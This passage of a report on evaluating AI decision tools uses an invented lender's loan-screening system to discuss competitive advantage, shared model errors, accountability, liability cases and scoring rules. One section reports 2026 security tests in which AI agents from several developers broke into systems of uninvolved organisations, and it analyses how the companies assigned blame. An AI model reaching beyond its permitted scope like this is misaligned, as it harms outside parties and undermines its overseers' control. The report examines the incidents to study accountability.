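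Others take a position closer to Kemp's. The Kenan Institute's *AI and Organizational Strategy*, from the University of North Carolina, treats AI as a strategic asset that helps a company keep adapting, not merely as a way to cut costs. McKinsey's *From AI table stakes to AI advantage* says that a lasting lead comes from building AI into data pipelines, workflows and *feedback loops*, in which results from use improve the next version. McKinsey advises companies on such projects, so it has a commercial reason to hold this view.

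Barney and Kemp agree that buying the same tool as everyone else gives no durable advantage. Barney accepts that a company can gain an advantage through how it uses AI, though he attributes it to human creativity. They disagree over whether a company can adapt AI to itself in ways that rivals would find too costly to copy. To settle this, researchers would have to follow competitors with the same tools for several years and see whether differences in performance persist. Nobody in this dispute offers such a study of companies, but there is one of chess players.

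### What chess shows about skill with AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed 112 players through 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017. The same people competed in three formats. In conventional chess they played unaided. In *centaur* chess they could consult a chess program, or *engine*, during the game. In engine chess the programs played alone, but people chose and tuned them beforehand.

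In conventional chess games, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher (about 183 points) was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. This effect almost disappeared in centaur and engine games. The strength of a player's engine did not predict wins or losses either, probably because everyone could get a strong engine cheaply or for free. Draws made up 39% of conventional games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

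Some players still won more often than others. Krakowski and colleagues rated each player's skill at working with engines from their earlier results in centaur and engine tournaments. A player one standard deviation better on this measure was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. This skill was unrelated to ordinary chess skill in centaur games. The relationship was negative in engine games, but the evidence is weak because it comes from 84 games and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

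The researchers found no account of how players added value in engine chess, and without one the skill would also be hard for rivals to copy. This supports Kemp's view that people can build a lasting advantage around a tool that everyone has. It also fits Barney's view that the tool itself is not the source of that advantage.

The result may not apply directly to business, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. The engines were also far stronger than the players, with an average rating of 3,155 against about 1,800. Part of the measured skill may only reflect past wins. To address this, the researchers used a second measure, the number of different engines a player had tried, which was also associated with fewer losses in centaur games.

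The hypothetical lender's tool outperforms its officers by much less than a chess engine outperforms human players. The tool is right 90% of the time and the officers 81%, so knowing how to read a trader's accounts still matters. But the officer who is best without AI may not be the best with it. When the lender recruits, it could give candidates two sets of files, one to judge alone and one to judge with AI recommendations, some of which are wrong.

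### Evidence on decisions and output

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in using it. On 18 tasks about developing and selling a new product, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Below-average consultants improved by 43% and above-average ones by 17%. On a business problem chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

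Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to business performance over five months. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial did 15% to 20% better with it, depending on the version of the paper, and those who had been doing badly did 8% to 10% worse.

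AI narrowed the performance gap between consultants in one trial and widened it between entrepreneurs in the other. A likely reason is that the consultants were given set tasks, while the entrepreneurs had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. If so, AI might reduce the advantage of a firm with better analysts, while a firm that is better at judging which advice to take might pull further ahead. Both trials used a model from 2023, and newer models may well solve the problem that GPT-4 could not.

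More recent work suggests that how managers phrase a question still matters. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models on 30 business scenarios containing vague or missing information. The models' advice improved after people cleared up the ambiguities, especially in respecting the scenario's constraints. The study scored the advice with an automated method that had been checked against human judgement, so the results don't show whether a company following the advice would have earned more. The advantage is probably temporary, since rivals can also learn to ask clearer questions.

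More work does not necessarily produce more results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). This is possibly because somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

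McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, shows a similar gap at company level. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and both high adoption and disappointing profits could persuade companies to buy it. The earnings result also relies on respondents' own judgement, and a company that reports higher earnings may have rivals whose earnings rose just as much.

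The invented lender has a similar gap. Each officer now handles more files, but the lender still receives the same number of applications, which limits how many loans it can make. It could earn more by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $400 and an unpaid one costs it $3,600. The lender then breaks even on a trader with a 90% chance of repaying (0.9 × $400 = 0.1 × $3,600), which is why it uses that threshold.

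If the wrongly refused traders have an average 95% chance of repaying, each would have earned the lender $200 on average (0.95 × $400 − 0.05 × $3,600). About 930 of them a year never get the decision changed, so the lender loses about $186,000 a year, or 40% of its net saving. This figure excludes the traders' own losses.

### When rivals use the same model

Dobra-Kiel worries that companies using the same model may share its mistakes even if their data differ. In her World Economic Forum essay, she argues that the model can organise different data in the same way and lead companies to similar assumptions.

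Suppose a rival lender wrongly refuses 8% of the sound traders who apply to it. If its mistakes were unrelated to the invented lender's, it would refuse about 74 of the 930 traders the invented lender refused and could lend to the other 856, earning about $171,000 a year. Now suppose the tool caused all 930 refusals, the rival buys the same tool, and the rival's officers also accept 85% of wrong recommendations. The rival would then refuse about 790 of the traders and earn only about $28,000 a year from the rest. Most of the traders would be unable to borrow from either lender, and both lenders would lose the business.

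Shared mistakes could be more dangerous when the tool underestimates risk. If it underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, every lender that uses it will have too many restaurant loans when the sector has a bad year.

Experiments provide good evidence that AI makes people's output more alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that readers rated stories written with ideas from an AI as more creative, but that those stories resembled one another more than stories people wrote alone. Boston Consulting Group reported that, in its experiment with 758 consultants, the AI's fairly uniform output reduced the diversity of the group's ideas by 41%.

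Buying from another developer may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The invented lender's second tool is still a good fallback if a supplier withdraws, but it may catch fewer of the first tool's mistakes than the lender hopes.

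AI models differ in some ways that matter for strategy. When Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave models instructions based on flawed assumptions, some challenged the assumptions and others followed them. A company using one model could therefore be warned about a bad plan while a company using another is not.

None of these experiments followed competing companies as they chose a market or set a price. Managers also discuss an AI's suggestions and reject some of them, so companies' final choices may differ more than the suggestions do. This is less likely at lenders that mostly accept a tool's recommendations.

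A company can run a simple test on a strategic question. Its managers write down their own options first, then ask several widely used AI products the same question. Competitors have probably also seen any option that appears on every list. It may still be the best choice, but the company should not expect to be the only one to choose it.

### After a rival buys the tool

If the invented lender has the tool for two years before its rivals, it keeps about $928,000, less the cost of installing it. Once its rivals have the tool too and competition has lowered fees, most of the $464,000 a year goes to traders. The supplier may take some of the rest by raising its licence fee, because it knows the lender would find it hard to switch.

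The lender would still need the tool. Without it, the lender would have to charge the same lower fees while paying 19 officers, and would be $464,000 a year worse off than its rivals. Barney similarly argues that common resources may be essential for survival even though they give no advantage. But matching rivals is a weaker reason than a lasting lead for accepting risks to traders or the loss of the officers' own expertise.

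The lender's repayment records might give it something that rivals cannot buy. The supplier could train a version of the tool on some of them and keep the rest for a test. Suppose the test uses 2,400 loans that officers made before the tool arrived, of which 120 went unpaid:

| | Standard tool | Version trained on the lender's records |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid loans it would have refused | 50 of 120 | 62 of 120 |
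| Repaid loans it would have refused | 150 | 150 |

On 12,000 such loans a year, the trained version would prevent about 60 more unpaid loans than the standard tool, worth $216,000 (60 × $3,600). The evidence for this is moderate, and the true gain could be much smaller. If the trained version caught 20 unpaid loans that the standard tool missed, and missed eight that the standard tool caught, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time.

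A rival can also train the tool on its own records. If its traders behave like the lender's, it will make about the same gain, as Kemp's point about shared patterns implies. The lender's gain is more likely to last if it comes from traders whom few rivals serve. For example, the lender may have lent to seasonal businesses for 20 years while other lenders avoided them. To find out where its gain comes from, it should compare the two versions separately on seasonal and other loans. This would need a larger test, because a difference of 12 loans is too small to split between the two groups.

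The records cover only traders who got a loan. The lender could fill some of that gap by grounding the AI, in Kemp's sense, and producing new data. Each year it could lend to 200 traders picked at random from those just below the threshold, who have about an 85% chance of repaying. On average each loan would lose $200 (0.85 × $400 − 0.15 × $3,600), so the data would cost about $40,000 a year. About 30 of the traders would fail to repay and might end up worse off, so the lender should keep these loans small and tell the traders how it chose them.

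A rival could run the same experiment, but it would have to wait for its own loans to fall due before it learned anything. If the loans last two years, a lender that starts first stays about two years ahead, as long as it keeps running the experiment and the results keep improving its decisions.

The lender could lose this lead through its own supplier. If the contract lets the supplier use the lender's records to improve the standard tool, every other customer benefits. The contract should forbid this, although Kemp warns that such clauses are easy to get around. The supplier could tell a rival, without sharing any records, that lending to traders just below the threshold produces useful data.

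## Assigning responsibility for the effects

When the invented lender refuses the trader whose shop flooded, everyone involved can truthfully point to someone else. The officer relied on a summary that left out the flood. The supplier built the tool that wrote the summary but did not decide the loan. The chief executive cut the team from 19 officers to 10 but never saw the file. People use the word "responsible" in four senses, and the lender needs to keep them apart:

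- *Causing* an effect means contributing to what brought it about.
- *Power to prevent* it means having the authority, information and time to stop it.
- *Answerability* means having to explain the effect inside the organisation and put it right.
- *Legal liability* means that a court or regulator can order someone to pay or to change what they do.

In the trader's case, the tool's summary and the officer's signature caused the refusal. The supplier could have prevented it by correcting the tool, and so could the officer if she had seen the insurer's letter. The head of lending, whom the lender has named as decision owner, has to explain the refusal to the chief executive. If the trader went to court, she would probably sue the lender, because it turned her down.

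### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. Society normally holds people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both because the maker decides in advance how it will behave. But if a machine's behaviour changes as it learns during operation, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, and blaming either would be unfair. Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

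Critics object to different parts of Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility is more flexible than Matthias assumes, because people can demand an explanation from an organisation and expect it to improve even if nobody deserves blame. Peter Königs (2022) doubts that a gap would be a serious problem even if one existed. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps, which concern blame, explanations to the people harmed, accountability to the public, and the duty to prevent future harm. On their account, an organisation might close some of these gaps and leave others open.

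For most organisations, a simpler reply to Matthias's argument is that errors can be unpredictable one by one but predictable in number. The invented lender cannot know which recommendations will be wrong. In its audit, though, the AI was wrong on 10% of files and officers accepted 85% of the wrong recommendations, so the lender can expect about 1,700 of them to get through each year (20,000 × 0.10 × 0.85). By continuing to use the tool, it accepts that number, and somebody can answer for that choice. Matthias's argument has more force for kinds of error that nobody could have anticipated.

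In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*: when many officials contribute to a policy, it is hard to find anyone who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, because neither requires finding out what each person knew and could have done. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, listing many hands among the barriers to accountability, along with the habit of blaming the computer.

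The model developer, the supplier, the manager who bought the tool, the chief executive and the officer all had some control over the decision to refuse the flooded trader. The problem is therefore one of many hands rather than a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. The lender can deal with it by deciding in advance which part each person answers for.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

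The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of a technological system and suffer harm as a result.

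One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. Much of the blame fell on the operators, but a light in the control room had misled them. It showed that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the valve was stuck open. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and handed control to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Elish argues that even when operators are partly at fault, accounts of an accident tend to give them more of the blame than their share of the control.

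Some practitioners still put responsibility with the person closest to the decision. Promise Akwaowo, who works on AI governance at Royal Mail Group, writes that it should never lie "anywhere but with the human in the loop". That would be reasonable if the officer had the time and evidence to judge the file, but otherwise it would make the officer a crumple zone. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a warning that patients as well as clinicians can become scapegoats when people join an opaque process. At the lender, a manager might blame the trader for not mentioning the flood, although nobody asked her about it.

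An evaluator can check whether an officer is at fault by comparing her with her colleagues. The lender's 10 officers each see about 20 planted errors a year, and together they catch 15%. Suppose one officer catches none. If all ten were equally careful, a particular officer would have about a 4% chance of catching none (0.85 to the power of 20), and the chance that at least one of the ten would catch none is about 33%. The lender should therefore not discipline her on this evidence alone. If all ten officers miss the same kind of error, the fault probably lies in the tool or the working conditions, and whoever controls those should answer for it.

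### Listing the effects and who could prevent them

The invented lender should list the effects first, then name who is responsible for them. If it started with job titles, it would probably list only the effects that each department already measures.

Some effects take a long time to appear. A borrower can stop repaying a two-year loan long after an officer approved it, and the manager who chose the tool may have left by then. Accountability should therefore stay with the post, and a departing decision owner should hand over a written list of effects still developing.

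Other effects fall on people who have no part in the decision. If one in ten of the 1,050 wrongly refused traders closed her business, and each of those businesses had one employee, 105 employees would lose their jobs. They never applied for a loan, so they can't appeal, and the lender has no record of them. The lender could learn about them by asking the traders in its yearly sample of refusals what happened next.

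For each effect, the evaluator then asks who had the power to prevent it. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the lawyer Guido Calabresi, proposes placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The fault that records insurance payouts as new loans is an example. The supplier can correct it once for all its customers, while every lender that uses the tool would have to keep checking files by hand, so the supplier should answer for the repair. Until then, only the lender can stop the wrong refusal letters, so the head of lending answers for the manual checks. Two parties can be responsible for the same effect, as long as each has a task and a date.

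### When the named person cannot stop the system

Organisations often record these names in a responsibility chart. A common version, *RACI*, shows who is responsible for the work, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. The invented lender's chart makes the head of lending accountable for wrong refusals. She learns about the insurance fault on a Monday and wants to switch the tool off, but other people control everything she would need to do that.

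| What she needs to stop the tool | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Permission to suspend the service | The operations director, who signed the contract |
| A change to the officers' screens | The technology manager |
| Enough officers to decide 385 files a week without the tool | The chief executive, who set the team at 10 |
| Looser targets while officers work more slowly | The finance director |

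The chart looks complete, but the person it names as accountable can only send emails. At 130 wrong refusals a year, the fault affects two or three more traders each week while she waits for replies. If someone later asks who was accountable, she will take the blame, despite her more senior job title, for a fault she had no power to fix.

The lender can correct this by giving her the missing powers or by moving the accountability to the chief executive, who already has them. Giving her the powers is usually better, because she is closer to the decision and will hear about a fault sooner. She needs the power to suspend the tool for some or all files without asking permission, refuse a new version, relax the targets, and spend a set amount on overtime.

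The power to stop a tool also depends on having a fallback. With 10 officers, a full stop adds 180 files a week to the backlog, so the head of lending would hesitate to order one. She could more easily order a partial stop for files with irregular accounts, because officers already have 96 minutes for each of these and would roughly keep up. ITPro recommends testing how quickly an organisation can withdraw an AI agent's authority. The lender could test this by having her order a partial stop on an ordinary working day and timing how long it takes before officers see files without recommendations.

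### Naming one decision owner

*How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an article from the London School of Innovation (LSI), recommends named roles over committees. It lists separate owners for the business outcome, model risk, data quality and incident response, and someone who can pause the system. The article offers no evidence that organisations with named roles do better, but the reasoning is sensible, because each member of a committee can assume that another is watching.

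Even when five people are named, it can be unclear who is accountable for the result, so one of them should be responsible for the decision as a whole, much as One New Zealand requires a business owner for every agent. The others answer to that person for their own tasks. At the lender, the technology manager tests new versions of the tool and a credit analyst tracks unpaid loans, but the head of lending has to notice if either of them stops.

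Even so, she shouldn't be held responsible for choices that others made over her objections. If she asks for 14 officers and the chief executive refuses, the decision record should include the request, the date and the refusal. The chief executive is then responsible for mistakes caused by the resulting shortage of time. Managers who set pay and targets also belong on the chart, since targets can influence a decision without anyone changing the tool, as the plaintiffs allege in the nH Predict case.

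Donna Wilczek, an executive at the invoicing software company Basware, told ITPro that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." Jerry Caviston, an executive at the software company Archive360, told ITPro that a supplier may share responsibility for a defect, but that a company which connects an agent to its own systems can't shift the blame to the supplier when something goes wrong. Software companies benefit when their customers accept responsibility, so customers should get the supplier's share of responsibility in writing.

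### Splitting responsibility with the supplier

LSI lists four subjects that a supplier contract should settle: updates, performance, use of data, and liability. For the invented lender, the contract could include these terms:

- The tool must be right on at least 90% of the lender's test files, or the lender can leave without a penalty.
- The supplier must correct a fault that causes wrong refusals within ten working days, and pay for the manual checks until then.
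- Each side must tell the other about a suspected fault within two days, and the lender is the one that informs traders.
- The supplier must provide the technical evidence the lender needs to answer a court or regulator.
- The supplier must give the lender an *indemnity*, a promise to cover specified losses, for harm from defects in the tool.

The supplier will probably ask for a cap on its liability. Suppose the licence costs $150,000 a year and the contract sets the cap at one year's fees. An unannounced change to the model then leads to 100 extra unpaid loans, costing the lender $3,600 each, or $360,000 in total. The supplier pays $150,000 and the lender bears the other $210,000. The lender could negotiate a higher cap for changes made without notice, because the supplier can avoid those losses by giving notice.

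A contract only divides the cost between the lender and the supplier. The trader has no contract with the supplier, and an indemnity that repays the lender does not reopen her shop. The lender therefore has to offer her a remedy without waiting for the two companies to settle who was at fault.

### How companies described the 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, during security tests by Irregular, a testing company in Tel Aviv, AI agents from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The developers and Irregular described their own roles differently. These incidents were separate from the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which also involved OpenAI's agents.

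Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that a Meta spokesperson attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Meta's contractor. Hamit (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Meta also said it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

OpenAI also referred to a "misconfiguration" in the testing environment. An unnamed source told Griffin and Metz that the test was the same Irregular evaluation that had led to Anthropic's incidents.

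Google emphasised its model's behaviour. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that the model had stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the three organisations knew, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. She added that the breaches showed the importance of training models to act responsibly. Google saw no need for a public announcement because it believed its safeguards had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

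Irregular confirmed that all the breaches came from the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. Its spokesperson said "all known issues on our end were remedied and resolved weeks ago". The spokesperson accepted that some of the problem was Irregular's but did not say how much.

Of the four senses of responsibility, these statements deal mostly with cause. In the passages the outlets quoted, no company named a person who could have stopped the tests or said who would have paid if an outside organisation had suffered a loss. Meta's account may be right about the cause, but Meta chose the contractor and supplied the model, so it also had some power to prevent the breach.

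Each developer also decided for itself when to inform the public. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) shows that the four companies disclosed the same issue separately, with Google last. A supplier contract can avoid some of this by stating who informs outsiders and how soon. The invented lender's contract already includes its duty to inform traders, and the lender should extend that duty to anyone else a fault in the tool might affect.

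### Companies answer for their chatbots

In November 2022, after a death in his family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, because the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as another page of the website explained. Air Canada refused his claim.

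In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal found *negligent misrepresentation*, meaning that the airline had carelessly given wrong information on which Moffatt reasonably relied, and awarded him about C$650 plus interest and fees.

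The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but its reasoning would be hard for another deployer to avoid. If the invented lender's chatbot told a trader that she need not mention the flood, the lender could hardly refuse her and then blame the chatbot.

### Can a supplier be liable for screening applicants?

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court has to decide whether the company that provides a screening tool can be liable along with the employers that use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none. Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Mobley sued Workday, but none of the employers, in February 2023.

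US employment discrimination laws apply to employers and their "agents". In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's claim that Workday had intentionally discriminated, but allowed his claim of *disparate impact* to proceed, which means that an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. She reasoned that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* reports that she rejected his separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

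An agent usually acts under someone else's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang argues that they still have enough control for Workday to be their agent, because they can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual outcomes. A client likewise controls a professional without directing every judgement. Chang would not count a company that only provides a database as an agent, because its product doesn't influence who gets rejected. His argument also implies that employers' powers over Workday give them the means to prevent a discriminatory result.

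The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The case has since moved through several stages:

- In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. More than 15,000 had joined by October 2026.
- In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, including those of applicants from other states. The law firm podcast Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that this was not a ruling on the merits.
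- In September 2026 the applicants asked her to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, as Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, reported.
- On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to dissolve the age group. She will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

Workday says it is a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that each employer configured the software and decided whom to reject, so the court would have to examine, job by job, whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also argues that most people in the age group have no evidence that the AI ever scored them. If Judge Lin dissolves the group, Workday wants the court to dismiss those people's claims without barring them from suing individually,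 according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

Workday's best evidence so far is that the applicants reported rejection or silence from almost 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature, as well as from 112 that had. This only slightly weakens the claim that the AI caused the rejections. Most job applications end in rejection or silence everywhere, so the court would need the rates for each group of applicants at both kinds of employer. The applicants' expert could not analyse age because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it.

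Even if Workday loses, employers will not escape liability. According to the National Law Review, no federal statute excuses an employer because a vendor made or influenced the decision. In its alert *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, the law firm Smith Gambrell Russell expects disputes over joint liability and indemnities, as well as claims against employers that use such tools. The court has ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, which could help applicants find those employers.

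*Mobley* concerns employment law, so a win for the applicants would not automatically make the lender's supplier liable for its recommendations. The lender can still learn from Workday's defence, because a supplier that wants to avoid liability has a reason to argue that its customers control every decision. The lender should ask its supplier to state in the contract what the tool decides by default. It should also keep its own record of each setting it changes.

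### Duties and compensation in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document how it works, design it to keep logs, correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, make sure the data it feeds in suits the system's purpose, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. A deployer whose decision owner can't stop the system may therefore find it hard to comply. Breaches of most of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

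A deployer also takes on the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general system for a high-risk purpose that the supplier did not intend. If officers at the invented lender used an ordinary chatbot to judge whether traders were creditworthy, the lender could become the legal supplier of a high-risk system without having built anything. The same might happen if the lender retrained its lending tool on its own repayment records without the supplier's involvement.

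The AI Act gives people no right to compensation, but a trader might have one under the GDPR, which lets people claim for damage caused by a breach of its rules. If several organisations are responsible for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares from them. The trader therefore avoids the problem of many hands, because she does not have to work out how the lender and the supplier should divide the blame.

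The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective AI system can therefore claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must still show that the system was defective and caused the damage, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that come from its own updates. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

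The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic system might have a claim, but a trader who lost her business after a wrong refusal would have to rely on the GDPR and national law instead. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

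### The invented lender's responsibility table

The table assumes that the lender has given the head of lending the powers she lacked.

| Effect | How the lender would notice | Who can prevent it | Who answers for it | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | A yearly sample of refusals, and appeals | Officers, if they have time to read the file; the supplier, if the fault recurs | Head of lending | The lender, if its process broke the law |
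| Bad loans | More than 5% of loans go unpaid | Head of lending, who sets the repayment threshold | Head of lending | The lender, less anything the supplier owes under the contract |
| Discriminatory patterns | A comparison of refusal rates between groups each quarter | The credit analyst, who makes the comparison; the supplier, who can change the model | Head of lending | The lender, and possibly the supplier if courts extend the argument in *Mobley* |
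| Supplier's model change | Notice from the supplier, and a retest on 200 files | The supplier, by giving notice; the technology manager, by testing first | Head of lending, once the lender uses the new version | The supplier up to its cap, and the lender for any claims from traders |

The chief executive answers for any of these effects to the extent that they follow from the size of the team.

Loan officers do not appear in the row on discriminatory patterns because they would have little chance of seeing one. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 applicants are over 60, and the lender refuses 48% of them and 38% of the rest. It then refuses 400 more older traders than it would at the lower rate. Each officer handles about 400 applications from older traders a year and refuses 192 of them instead of 152, which is less than one extra refusal a week. The credit analyst would see the gap at once in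 the yearly totals.

Older traders may differ in their accounts or in the loans they ask for, so the gap does not prove discrimination. The analyst should have the panel of senior officers review refusals from both groups and compare the share that were wrong in each group. If the panel finds more wrong refusals among older traders, the head of lending has to decide whether to suspend the tool for them, and the supplier has to look for the cause.

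LSI proposes a test for arrangements like this one. If an AI-supported decision caused harm, the organisation should be able to explain within days what happened, who owned each part, what evidence they used, and what will change before the system restarts. The lender could try this test on the insurance-payout fault. Because it already knows what went wrong, it can check whether the people listed in the table reach the right explanation from their records.

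## Reaching a verdict, recording it and reviewing it again

The invented lender now has evidence on all four questions, and someone has to decide whether it should keep using the tool for loan decisions. There are four possible verdicts:

- *Approve*: the lender uses the tool as it is until the next review.
- *Approve with conditions*: the lender uses the tool while named people make specific changes by set dates.
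- *Redesign*: the lender changes how officers and the tool work together, limits the tool's use in the meantime, and evaluates the new arrangement before relying on it.
- *Stop*: the lender withdraws the tool and switches to its fallback.

Conditional approval suits a weakness that does little harm while someone fixes it, such as a refusal letter that leaves out one of the documents the tool read. A weakness in the process calls for a redesign. If officers accept 85 of every 100 wrong recommendations, a six-month deadline for fixing the problem does not protect the traders who apply before then. Stopping is right when the law forbids the use, or when no change the lender could afford would reduce the harm enough. Stopping also harms some traders, because the queue grows by 180 files a week without the tool.

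### Average or minimum

The lender scores each question from 1 to 5, where 3 means good enough for a decision with these stakes. It scores control and contestability separately. It should write down what a 3 requires before it sees the results, or evaluators will be tempted to change the standard afterwards.

| Question | What earns a 3 | What the lender found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Officers can decide the most urgent files without the tool, and the lender knows how long a switch takes | 205 of 385 files a week without the tool, and 12 weeks to switch | 3 |
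| Control | Officers with the tool are right at least as often as the tool alone | 88.5% against 90% | 2 |
| Contestability | At least a quarter of wrongly refused traders get the decision changed | 120 of about 1,050 | 2 |
| Advantage | The tool pays for itself after the cost of review | A saving of $464,000 a year, which rivals could copy | 4 |
| Responsibility | A named owner can stop the tool | The head of lending can, but has not yet timed a stop | 4 |

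The tool's average score is (3 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4) ÷ 5 = 3.0, so it passes if the lender requires an average of at least 3. If the lender requires at least 3 on every question, the tool fails because it scored 2 on control and contestability, and it goes back for redesign.

The lender should use the minimum score, because the high and low scores affect different people. The lender keeps the saving, while traders are harmed when officers miss errors and appeals never happen. Giving the low-scoring questions extra weight in an average doesn't solve this, because high scores elsewhere can still offset them. If control and contestability count double, the average falls to 2.7 and the tool fails, but scores of 5 for advantage and responsibility would bring it back to 3.0.

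*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum rule for outside reviews. Assessors grade about 40 topics from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"), and a single "lagging" grade limits the whole system to the second-lowest of four overall ratings. The lowest rating is for cases where the assessors did not get the access they needed. The lender should likewise count a question nobody could answer as not passed, rather than leave it out of the calculation.

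A minimum rule can also fail a sound system because of a scoring error. Suppose a system deserves a 3 on all five questions, and assessors have a 10% chance of marking any one of them a point too low. The chance of at least one 2 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 40 topics, even a 2% chance of a low mark on each would fail a sound system 55% of the time. Three of the six experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed about their method thought that inconsistent judgement between assessors, among other things, could lead to errors. The lender should therefore keep the number of questions small, have two people score them separately, and recheck the evidence whenever either gives a 2.

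### The effect of one condition

The cheapest change for the lender is to help officers keep their first answer when they are right and the AI is wrong, which they did in only 15 of 60 such cases in its audit. Suppose the lender trains officers on files where the tool is known to have failed, and asks them to name the fact that changed their mind before they give up their first answer. In the next audit, officers keep their answer in 36 of the 60 cases where only they are right, and still switch to the AI's answer in 120 of the 150 cases where only the AI is right.

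- Right decisions: 750 + 120 + 36 = 906 of 1,000, or 90.6%.
- Before the change: 88.5%.
- The AI without officers: 90%.
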